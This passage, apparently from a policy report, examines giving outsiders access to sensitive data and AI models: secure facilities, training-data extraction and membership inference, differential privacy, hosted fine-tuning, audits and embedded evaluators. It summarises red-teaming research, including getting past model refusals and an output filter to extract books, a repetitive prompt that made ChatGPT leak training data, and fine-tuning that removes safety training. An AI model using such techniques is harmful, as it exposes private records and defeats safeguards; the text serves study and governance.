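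A neural network can undo some of this protection because it has many units, each with its own weights. If a unit in the first layer switches on for only one patient in the group, that unit's part of the update depends on that patient alone, and the same division recovers that patient's record. A dishonest coordinator could choose the weights it sends out to make this happen more often.

Updates can also leak text in an even simpler way, by revealing which tokens it contains. Many language models begin with a table that has one row of weights for each token. Unless the model uses the same table for its last layer, training on a note changes only the rows for tokens in that note. If a clinic's update changes the row for a rare drug, the coordinator learns that the drug appears in the clinic's notes.

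Hospitals can hide their individual updates with a form of multi-party computation. Suppose two hospitals want to send 300 and −40 for the age weight. They agree on a secret random number, say 1,000, which one adds and the other subtracts. The coordinator receives 1,300 and −1,040, which don't individually reveal the original numbers but still add up to 260. With only two hospitals, either one can subtract its own number from the total and learn the other's, so the method needs many participants, most of whom don't conspire. Hospitals can also add random noise to their updates, which makes the model somewhat less accurate.

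Another drawback of federated learning for hazardous data is that every site receives a copy of the model. Hospitals may not mind this if the model only predicts how long patients stay. But if several laboratories trained a model on BDL-4 data this way, each would hold the weights that Bloomfield and colleagues want to keep inside a TRE. They instead propose using federated learning to train systems that detect misuse. Institutions could learn from each other's suspicious incidents without sharing the underlying records, and a copy of the resulting detector would be much less dangerous. The institutions would still have to agree on rules and use compatible systems.

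### What researchers complain about

Scientists' most common complaint is about waiting. Bloomfield and colleagues report that committees at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, can take months to decide who may use genetic data. Some applicants found the decisions arbitrary or suspected that officials disliked their line of research, and appealing is difficult or impossible. In *How to access the OpenSAFELY Analytics Platform*, NHS England promises results by 31 May 2026 for applications made between 23 February and 30 April. Applicants might therefore wait between about a month and 14 weeks, depending on when they applied. Anyone who missed the window would have to wait for another.

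A facility can also close while a project is under way. OpenSAFELY was effectively shut for a time in July 2024 because of changes to its governance (OpenSAFELY, 2024). By January 2026, researchers had lost access to Optum's records until Optum and NHS England could agree on funding. N3C reopened on 2 March 2026 (Case Western Reserve University, *N3C Platform has Officially Reopened*, 2026). In July, however, it had restored only the COVID-19 data and expected to add the rest in the autumn or winter (NCATS, *National Clinical Cohort Collaborative (N3C) Community Forum*, 2026).

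The UK Biobank closure affected more people, with more than 20,000 researchers losing access to its platform in April 2026. Most had presumably done nothing wrong. UK Biobank planned to reopen the platform (*UKB-RAP*) gradually from September, at first without letting researchers take out results. Human checkers would then approve a limited number of downloads, and an automated system would take over by early 2027. The charity extended every project by six months, which replaces the lost time but may not help a doctoral student whose funding has run out.

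Researchers with their own copies of the data could have kept working through all of these closures. This is the strongest practical argument for allowing downloads, and people make a similar complaint when companies retire hosted models. But the leak that closed UK Biobank's platform began with people who could take data out.

Money is the other main complaint. SAIL and OpenSAFELY expect researchers to find funding for their projects, and a TRE with enough processors to train large models would cost far more. An academic at the University of Virginia says in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) that universities promote scientists for publishing code and weights, not for running a restricted service. The complaint is about hosted biological models, but a scientist who has to leave a model inside a TRE would also do more work and have less to show a promotion committee.

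Bloomfield and colleagues accept much of this. They want guaranteed deadlines for decisions, appeals to a neutral party, and clear rules from a proposed Pathogen Data Board, so that scientists don't spend months arguing over which level applies. They also want Congress to pay for a shared TRE that small laboratories could use, with fees covering some of its running costs. Deadlines and appeals could make an existing system fairer at modest cost. The shared TRE is a bigger commitment, but without it the strictest rules would favour large institutions that can afford their own secure computing.

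## Whether a finished model reveals its training data

A hospital can keep its records inside a secure facility and still reveal some of them through a model it trained there. Training rewards a language model for predicting each token exactly as it appears in the data. Suppose one letter says "Mrs Okafor's door code is 4471". The model can reduce its loss by learning how such letters are usually worded and by memorizing those four digits. Someone who later types the first half of the sentence may get the code from the model without seeing the letter.

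### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

A model has *memorised* a training example if its weights encode the example closely enough that someone could reproduce or detect it. *Extraction* means getting the model to output the example. Cooper (2026) points out in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that a model can memorise text that nobody manages to extract, so a failed attempt doesn't prove the text is absent.

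*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test. A researcher takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50. An outside attacker without the dataset needs only a way to send prompts, some idea of how the text begins (or luck), and a way to recognise a genuine match.

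Fifty tokens is about 37 words, which is usually too long for a coincidence. But a model might correctly continue a standard legal notice that it had never seen in that exact form. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore proposes counting a passage as extracted only if the model is more likely to produce it than similar text from outside its training data.

*Membership inference* means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker already has the record, or most of it, and usually needs the model's scores as well as the text it generates. Suppose the model's average loss on a patient's note is 2.1 per token, while a similar model trained on other data has a loss of 2.9. The gap suggests that the first model was trained on the note. If both models had a loss of 2.1, the note would just be easy to predict.

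The attacker learns only whether a particular record was in the training data, but that can be enough to do harm. If a clinic trained its model only on patients with HIV, anyone who can show that a person's record was used knows that the person has HIV.

Extraction and membership inference often threaten different records. In *Beyond Indistinguishability*, Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on emails from the energy company Enron. Repetitive messages such as form emails were among the easiest to extract, whereas membership inference worked best on emails that the model predicted much better after fine-tuning. A host that tests for only one attack could miss the records most exposed to the other.

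### From planted secrets to ChatGPT

In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Nicholas Carlini and others planted random numbers in training text and checked whether the finished model assigned them a higher probability than other numbers of the same length. It often did, even though learning a random number doesn't help a model predict anything else. They also trained a model on the Enron emails and recovered three of the real credit card and social security numbers in them.

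Two years later, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini and others attacked GPT-2 with no access to its training data. They generated 600,000 samples of text, picked out 1,800 that looked memorised, and confirmed that 604 of them came from the training data. Some included people's names and contact details, and a few each appeared in only one document.

Chatbots are harder to attack this way because developers train them to answer questions instead of continuing a text. In 2023, Milad Nasr and others found that an odd, repetitive request made ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot and output training data. They recovered more than 10,000 examples for about $200. They didn't have OpenAI's dataset, so they counted only passages of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched text in a large collection of web pages. The longest was slightly over 4,000 characters.

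### Whole books from commercial models

In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover entire books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue, then kept asking for more. Two models refused at first, so the researchers used a known method of getting past refusals.

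They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and in the right order, and divided the total by the length of the book. The table gives their best result from each model for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Had to get past a refusal? | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the repeated requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
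| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

These figures can't be used to rank the models by risk, because the researchers used different settings for each. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but it may have memorised more than the 4% extracted, which was itself about 3,200 words.

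As a check, the team tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training. None of the models got past the first step, which makes it unlikely that they were producing the older books by guessing.

Most of the experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book, and the team had mostly chosen books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorised. Famous novels are copied and quoted many times online, while a patient's letter may appear in a dataset only once, so the results are weak evidence of how much of an ordinary record a model would reveal. However, GPT-2 could sometimes reproduce text that appeared in only one training document.

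Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Their method still worked on some of the systems when that period ended.

### Extraction through hosted fine-tuning

A customer who can fine-tune a hosted model may be able to extract more of its training data. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full passages. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row from the test books. Afterwards, the longest run exceeded 460 words. Fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels also led models to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect, which suggests that training on human-written prose makes the models reproduce text they learned earlier.

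The paper's most striking claim is that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper, who also worked on the experiments with commercial models, disputes this. He wrote his critique because people considering copyright lawsuits had asked him about the paper, and he has two main objections:

- The figure counts any match of five or more words. The researchers generated 100 passages for each excerpt, so they compared each book with roughly 100 times its own length in text. Some matches as ordinary as "two cups on the table" are bound to turn up.
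- The plot summaries in the prompts could give away some of the wording. The researchers removed five-word overlaps with the prompt, but shorter hints could remain.

The paper's own breakdown supports the first objection. A model trained on one author and tested on others covered 49% of a book on average, but only 5.6% of the covered words, or roughly 3% of a book, were in runs of 50 or more. Cooper also objects that the paper lacks tests for chance matches. The paper does report two comparisons with unrelated books, which put the chance level well below its results, but these wouldn't detect hints in the summaries.

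The worst cases are still serious. GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in passages of at least 50 words, and neither objection explains this. Cooper himself accepts that the longest passages are genuine extraction and that fine-tuning can reveal memorised text. A host that offers fine-tuning therefore has to test the fine-tuned models too.

### What makes text easier to extract

Extraction of training text becomes more common as models get larger and as the text appears more often in the training data, according to research summarised in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). Larger models can store more detail, and training can reinforce the same words each time they are repeated.

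The number of attempts matters as well. Liu, Evans and Xiong measure a passage's safety by the number of attempts an attacker would need on average, which they write as $2^b$. To estimate this, they look at where each correct token ranks in the model's predictions. A token ranked fourth can't have a probability above 1/4, because three others are at least as likely. If the correct tokens in a five-token passage rank 1, 1, 2, 1 and 4, the chance of producing the passage in one attempt is at most

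$$1 \times 1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{1}{8}$$

An attacker would need at least eight attempts on average, so $b$ is 3. The calculation assumes that the attacker knows all the preceding text and always picks the best settings, so a real attacker would usually need more.

The tests used open models that could be examined fully, not live commercial services. With a budget of $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) attempts, 20% of the tested book passages were extractable from Llama 3.1 8B. This fell to 0.4% for a version trained further to follow instructions and avoid reciting text, and to 0.03% when the API also restricted the scores it returned. Hiding scores seems more useful against extracting training text than against copying a model's abilities, which it does little to prevent.

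However, further training may hide memorised text without removing it. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* compared two versions of Llama 3.1 405B. The original readily reproduced books, while the version trained to follow instructions hardly did. After fine-tuning on Murakami's writing, the second version reproduced most of the text again.

### Removing duplicates and filtering answers

The easiest remedy is to remove repeated text before training. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022), Katherine Lee and others found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in a widely used collection of web text. Models trained on the cleaned data produced memorised text about ten times less often.

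This doesn't protect a record that appears only once. Liu, Evans and Xiong also warn that aggressively removing near-duplicates can make the remaining text more distinctive, and they found that an attacker could easily extract some unusual passages after learning how those passages began.

A host can also compare each answer with its training data and block any that match. This stops simple copying, but a filter for exact matches will miss a passage with a few changed words. Gemini's filter interrupted Ahmed and colleagues several times, and they got around it by changing their requests and settings. A strict filter can even help with membership inference, because if it blocks a sentence only when that sentence is in the training data, a block confirms that the sentence is there.

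Filters also work only while the host runs the model, because once a facility releases the weights, anyone who has them can run the model without the filter. Even on hosted models, it is hard to say how well filters work. Zhou and colleagues found that researchers test defences on commercial services less than half as often as they test attacks.

### What differential privacy promises

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. It compares two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ by a single record. Training involves random choices, so each dataset could produce many different models. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible models,

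$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

One record can multiply the probability of any result by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from $\delta$, a tiny allowance for exceptions. This factor is about 2.7 when $\varepsilon = 1$ and about 2,981 when $\varepsilon = 8$. The limit holds whatever an attacker later does with the model, including sending it millions of queries.

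A model that never saw Mrs Okafor's letter has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing her four-digit door code. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, training on the letter can raise this to at most about 1 in 3,700. If $\varepsilon$ is 8, the limit is about 30%, which is weak protection. But if the secret were a random nine-digit number, the same $\varepsilon$ would allow a chance of only about 3 in a million. These are worst cases, and real attacks usually do less well.

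Differential privacy limits how much training on a record can change the chance that a model produces it, but that chance can still be high. Suppose a model would complete a standard hospital letter correctly half the time without having seen it. A formula used by Liu, Evans and Xiong allows this to rise to 73% if the model is trained on the letter with $\varepsilon = 1$. Little of that success comes from the letter itself, so the patient has lost little privacy. The guarantee is less useful to a publisher who wants to stop a model from reproducing a famous poem, because the model could learn the poem from many other pages.

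### Training with clipping and noise

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing how the weights adjust to each example. For the hospital patients in the earlier example of federated learning, the calculated changes were (300, 5, 5) and (−40, 0, −1). Private training handles them in three steps:

1. Clip. The developer sets a limit on the total size of each patient's change, say 50. The first patient's change has a size of about 300, so the program divides it by six to get (50, 0.83, 0.83). The second has a size of about 40 and stays as it is. The total is now about (10, 0.83, −0.17), and no patient can shift it by more than 50.
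2. Add noise. The program adds a random number to each part of the total. If the typical size of this noise is 31, the first part of the total might come out as 41 or −21 instead of 10. This blurs what each patient contributed without hiding it completely, and with only two patients it also leaves little for the model to learn from. With half a million patients, the total could be much larger while the noise stayed the same.
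3. Count the privacy spent. Each update reveals a little about the data. Under the simplest rule the costs add up, so 100 updates at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ cost 1. More precise methods give a lower total, partly because each record takes part in only a few randomly chosen updates.

Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights that it published in September 2025. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), each of the 100,000 updates used about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, with noise of about 0.61 times the clipping limit. This gave $\varepsilon \le 2$, a factor of about 7.4, with $\delta$ around one in ten billion. The team tested about a million samples of training text and detected no memorisation, although it found some in every ordinary Gemma model.

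The guarantee protects individual sequences, not people or facts. According to Google's announcement of *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), the model essentially can't repeat a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally repeat one that appears in many. Google's mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. For seven copies of a sequence, the simplest calculation multiplies $\varepsilon$ by seven to give 14, a factor of $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million. Most sources, however, contributed each document fewer than three times.

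### The cost in accuracy

VaultGemma is much less capable than an ordinary model of its size. The table gives its percentage scores on three of the tests in Google's report:

| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion weights) | Gemma 3 (1 billion, not private) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion, from 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
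| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google estimates the gap at roughly five years of progress. Privacy explains only part of the gap, because Gemma 3 is also a newer design. Private training works best with a smaller model and far more examples per update than usual, so it needs more computing power to reach the same quality.

At its release, Google called VaultGemma the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. Companies can apply differential privacy to larger models if they use it only for fine-tuning, and *JAX-Privacy* (2026) reports that Google has done this with models of several billion weights. This leaves the original training data unprotected, which may be acceptable if that data was public and only the fine-tuning data is sensitive. VaultGemma's guarantee doesn't cover data added later, such as records that a hospital uses to fine-tune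 it. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) sets out a way to test the privacy of fine-tuning data, by fine-tuning VaultGemma and three ordinary models under three conditions: no protection, clipping alone, and full differential privacy.

Private fine-tuning can also make a model's output less accurate. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. They had it write articles from their titles and used software to check each claim against the original. On AI topics that couldn't have been in its earlier training data, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning. Private fine-tuning lowered this to 33.8% with $\varepsilon = 16$ and 31.6% with $\varepsilon = 8$. The model scored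 32.9% before fine-tuning, so at $\varepsilon = 8$ it seems to have learned nothing useful about these topics.

The drop was smaller on science topics, from 56.1% to 53.5%, probably because GPT-J had already learned something about them. Human raters also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles. The model left out facts it had failed to learn and often made up others. This is a serious drawback for a hospital, which may want a model that is both private and accurate.

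### Checks before a model leaves a secure facility

Output checkers can't check a model for patients' details by reading its weights, so they need other ways to judge whether it is safe to release. In its 2022 recommendations for secure facilities, GRAIMATTER, a British project led by the University of Dundee, advised discussing a model's release at the start of a project, because the choice of method can determine whether the model is safe to release. Some types of model, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, store training records and use them to make predictions, so releasing the model also releases those records.

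SACRO-ML, a free software package that grew out of this work, warns researchers about risky settings while they are building a model. For example, a decision tree might sort patients into groups so small that one contains a single person, and anyone who recognised that person's details could read their outcome from the tree. A researcher can prevent this by setting a minimum group size before training. The package also runs attacks on the finished model and writes a report for the checkers.

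For the membership test, the facility needs records that the researcher didn't use. Suppose a checker runs an attack on 1,000 training records and 1,000 unused ones, and it flags 100 of the first group and 10 of the second as training records. The attack classifies only 54.5% of the records correctly, barely better than tossing a coin. But 91% of the records it flagged were in the training data, so about 100 patients may be at risk. A checker who looked only at overall accuracy would probably approve the model.

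These tests show only that particular attacks failed, and a better attack may appear after the model has left the facility. They also suit small classifiers better than large language models, which can reveal text in many more ways. Differential privacy doesn't depend on guessing what attackers will try, but the facility has to accept a less accurate model and verify that the researcher implemented the method correctly. A cautious facility could ask for both the tests and differential privacy, or keep the model on its own systems and let approved users query it.

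None of this addresses the dangerous abilities that Bloomfield and colleagues fear a model could gain from biological data. Differential privacy hides what is particular to one record but preserves patterns that many records share, such as which changes make a virus spread more easily. So a model could pass every privacy check and still be too dangerous to release.

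## Adapting and studying a model without its weights

Besides answering outsiders' questions, a host can train a model on a customer's examples or run a researcher's experiment on the model's internal workings, and send back only the results. Companies already sell hosted training, and academics have built a system for remote experiments on open-weight models. The case for downloading the weights is stronger when someone wants to repeat an old experiment or study a model against its owner's wishes.

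### Fine-tuning on the host's machines

Suppose an insurance company wants a model to sort claims letters into the company's own categories. The company uploads a few thousand correctly labeled letters, the host trains the model on them, and the company then sends new letters to the adapted version.

If the host changed every weight, it would need a full-sized copy of the model for each customer. LoRA, the cheap form of fine-tuning that adds a small correction to the weights, avoids this. The host leaves each original table of weights, $W$, as it is and trains two much thinner tables, $B$ and $A$. The model then uses

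$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, together they contain 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many. Engineers call these two small tables an *adapter*. The host can keep one copy of the model in memory and switch adapters for each customer.

The saving is large. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning every weight of Llama 3.1 405B needs 3.25 terabytes of memory. That would take at least 41 Nvidia H100 processors, which together cost just over $1 million at the price they use. They note that cheaper methods such as LoRA can give somewhat worse results.

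Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by Mira Murati, launched a hosted training service called Tinker in 2025. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker* describes it as a service for researchers and developers who want to train open-weight models without managing the computers. Customers write the training procedure. In reinforcement learning, for example, they decide how to score the model's attempts, and Tinker updates the adapter. In early 2026, prices ran from about 3 cents to $13 per million tokens, depending on the model and the operation.

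Tinker's customers can also download their tuned weights and so avoid depending on the service, according to Sacra's *Tinker becomes metered model infrastructure*. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines added its own model, Inkling, in July 2026 and published the full weights.

Thinking Machines can give customers their adapters because anyone can download the original models. An adapter for a closed model would be of little use to a customer, since it modifies weights that the customer doesn't have. When researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the experiments on copyrighted books, the adapted models stayed with the providers. A customer in that position loses the adapted model if the provider retires the original.

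So Tinker shows that people can do serious training without handling the weights, but it doesn't show that developers of closed models will allow it. A hosted service also limits what customers can change. The insurance company can use an adapter to teach a model its categories, but a researcher who wants to remove half the layers or redesign the network needs much deeper access.

### What fine-tuning does to safeguards

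A model's refusal of harmful requests depends partly on its weights, so further training can weaken it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, cites 2023 work in which Lermen and others used LoRA to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B. That was an open-weight model, but customers who fine-tune a hosted model also choose the training data. Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce text from its original training data, as the experiments on books showed.

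A host has defences that the publisher of an open model lacks. The host sees the customer's training data and can reject it. It can also test the adapted model before the customer uses it, and run filters alongside the model that fine-tuning cannot remove. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in 2023, it said it would screen customers' examples with automated moderation. Screening can miss examples that look harmless individually but cause harm in combination, so a careful host would also test the adapted model.

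Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators fine-tune only in an isolated environment. This makes sense for evaluators who need to weaken a model's safeguards on purpose. A model might not explain something dangerous because it lacks the information or because it was trained to refuse, and an evaluator can find out which by removing the refusals.

### Which research needs which access

Bucknall and Trager proposed giving researchers only the access their work requires, and tried to find out what access that is. In April 2023, they collected safety research published since 2020 by five AI organisations, along with papers that cited it. They filtered these to 66 papers and recorded how each team had accessed the models it studied. They also interviewed 12 researchers.

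| Research area | Papers | Own organisation's model | API only | Open model | A mixture | What the work most needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment (making models do what people want) | 19 | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 | Fine-tuning, related models to compare |
| Evaluation (measuring abilities and safety) | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | Many samples, sometimes fine-tuning |
| Interpretability (explaining how models work inside) | 25 | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 | Reading and changing weights and activations |
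| Robustness (coping with attacks and unusual inputs) | 7 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | Scores, fine-tuning and gradients |

None of the 44 papers on alignment and interpretability relied on an API alone, but this doesn't prove that the researchers needed to download a model. The APIs of the time didn't expose a model's internal numbers, so nobody could have used one to study them. The sample also leans towards industry because the search began with companies' own publications. Only 18 papers came from academics alone, and just one of those teams had studied its own organisation's model.

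In the interviews, seven researchers, all from universities, said that a lack of suitable access often determined which projects they took on. Some wanted to study abilities that appear only in the largest models. One gave the example of telling a model that $x$ and $y$ stand for particular words and then using the letters instead. GPT-4 could follow this easily, but the open models of the time struggled, and there is little point in examining how a model does something it can't do reliably.

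That obstacle has shrunk because open models have improved a great deal since 2023. Missing information remains more of a problem. Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who explained a model's behaviour by assuming that its developer had trained it on human feedback. After publication, credible sources told him that this was wrong, which made his explanation irrelevant. Downloading the weights wouldn't necessarily have prevented the mistake, since weights don't include a record of how they were trained.

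Researchers who measured models' behaviour were the most content with an API, but even they complained about the price of collecting enough answers for a statistically sound result. OpenAI had a programme that subsidised researchers' use, though Bucknall and Trager thought it might not be enough.

### Why queries alone make a weak audit

An audit asks more of access than an ordinary experiment does, because other people may rely on its verdict that a model is safe. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that sending queries and reading the answers can't support such a verdict. They have several reasons:

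- Nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible inputs. A model might behave well on every test and badly when it meets a rare phrase.
- The auditor can't separate the parts of a system. If a chatbot refuses a request, the model may have refused, or a filter may have blocked a model that was willing to help. The difference matters if someone later finds a way around the filter.
- A developer who knows the tests can correct the answers to those tests and leave the underlying fault alone.
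- A model's answers may not reveal the real reasons for its decisions. A hiring model could pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way.

Access to a model's *gradients* can greatly reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. A gradient estimates how a small change to each number in a calculation would affect the result. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether replacing one token (a word or part of a word) in a prompt could make a model break its rules. If the prompt has 20 tokens and the vocabulary has 100,000, there are 2 million possible replacements. An auditor who can only send queries would have to try them one by one or guess. One backward pass through the model produces gradients that roughly rank all 2 million, so the auditor can test just the most promising few hundred.

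Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have access to documents, training data and the developer's own test results, which they call *outside-the-box* access. For example, an auditor who knows that a medical model was trained mostly on men's records will test it on women.

Casper and colleagues describe *de facto white-box* access, in which auditors can run whatever they like on a model but can't copy its parameters. By their count, it allows every technique that full access allows, including computing gradients, fine-tuning and studying the model's internal workings. This is the best evidence in the literature that a well-designed service could replace a download for auditors, but they argue only that this is possible in principle and did not test a working service.

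*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats queries more favorably, arguing that they produce concrete evidence about how the actual system behaves, work on any kind of model, and carry less risk than deeper access. It therefore considers them the minimum for an audit and asks when auditors need more. While lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google made the much stronger claim that there would always be better methods, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

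The two papers are closer than their titles suggest. Queries are enough to fail a model if one produces a dangerous answer, since that proves the model can give one, and access to gradients would not strengthen that proof. But queries are often not enough to pass a model, because even a thousand safe answers are weak evidence that the next will be safe.

### Sending an experiment to the model

A working service roughly like the one Casper and colleagues describe already exists for open-weight models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) presents NNsight, a free programming tool for experiments on a model's internal numbers, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that runs those experiments.

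One of their examples uses Llama 3.1 8B and the prompt "The truth is the". The researcher wants to see what happens if three units in one of the middle layers become strongly active. The experiment goes like this:

1. Write. The researcher names the layer and the three units, sets their value to 10, and marks the model's final scores as the result to save.
2. Package. NNsight turns these instructions into an *intervention graph*, a record of the extra calculations and the points where they join the model's own. Nothing has run yet.
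3. Send. The graph goes to NDIF, which already has the model loaded.
4. Run. The model processes the prompt normally until it reaches the chosen layer. The host's software then changes the three units, and the model carries on from there.
5. Return. NDIF sends back the values that the researcher marked, and nothing else.

The change reverses the meaning of the answer, so the model produces a word such as "lie" instead of "truth". This suggests that the three units affect whether the model completes the sentence with a truth or a falsehood. The researcher ran this experiment without a copy of the weights.

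If the model fits on the researcher's own computer, the same code runs there with one setting changed. NNsight can also collect gradients, alter weights and run training loops. Many researchers can share a single loaded model, so none of them has to pay for a dozen processors.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built NDIF because researchers were studying models far behind the best ones available. They examined 184 papers on how models work inside. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored under 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing scores 25%. Much better open models existed, but running them takes expensive hardware and specialised engineering. NDIF can host models as large as Llama 3.1 405B by splitting them across many processors.

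NDIF therefore makes it easier to study weights that are already public. The developer of a closed model would have to run a similar service itself or trust one like NDIF with its weights. It would also need stricter limits on what researchers can retrieve. It doesn't matter if a researcher retrieves weights that are already public, but even a closed model's internal values can help someone reconstruct its weights.

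The host could limit what it returns to summaries, such as how often changing a unit reversed the model's answer. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees thought some methods could work this way, mapping which parts of a model matter without revealing the underlying numbers. Another objected that such a map would still reveal how many parts the model has and how large they are. A third said interpretability research currently needs everything, including full access to the code.

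The intervention graph might help here, because the host receives a list of operations it can inspect before running them. But someone would have to decide which results are safe to release, as output checkers do in a secure facility for medical data. Researchers often choose their next measurement after seeing a strange result, so they would test far fewer ideas if each result took a week to approve.

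### What deeper access puts at risk

Developers give security as a reason for limiting evaluators' access. RUSI tried to set out the risks one by one in a study that drew on three workshops between October and December 2025 and consultations with 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and staff at AI companies. Google supported the project.

The table gives some of its ratings for closed models. "High" means the access is a main route to the harm, and "medium" means it makes the harm noticeably easier.

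| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send queries and read outputs | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Read weights and internal numbers | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Change weights or safeguards | Medium | High | High | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model carries the most risk overall, but that every kind of access carries some. The risk ratings, which they describe as indicative, are experts' judgements rather than counts of actual incidents, and some of the threats are hypothetical.

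The high rating for theft in the second row covers both evaluators who can copy the weights, and so steal the model directly, and those who can only run approved calculations on the weights and would have to rebuild the model from the results. The study's recommendations include environments from which nobody can export files, so a host that followed them could offer much of the access in the second row at a lower risk than the table suggests.

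Its other recommendations are mostly standard computer security practice. Developers should make evaluators' logins expire automatically and record what they do in each session. Evaluators should store transcripts safely and report breaches. Both sides should agree in advance on what to do if an evaluator discovers a dangerous ability.

The larger problem is that nobody has agreed on how much access is enough. Developers who sign a European code of practice commit to giving outside evaluators "sufficient access" to their models, including internal parts where appropriate, but the code doesn't define the phrase. Kembery and Reed called developers' access decisions ad hoc and opaque in 2024. Hurel and colleagues still found them ad hoc in May 2026, with no shared international standard.

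### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to give outside evaluators access closer to an employee's. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic and said they should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control. OpenAI made a similar commitment within days. These *embedded evaluators* could watch training, question staff and see how each company uses its models, which no API allows.

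Anthropic's first choice drew criticism. It named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and said it would pay for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

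Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which relies on unnamed sources, says that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that reports would reveal trade secrets, or that evaluators would take them to a rival. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

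Both companies disputed this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could say whether it had made major cuts.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced more generous terms for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined cuts. METR can object to the cuts publicly without revealing what was cut.

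Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
- Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to cuts that they can challenge publicly.
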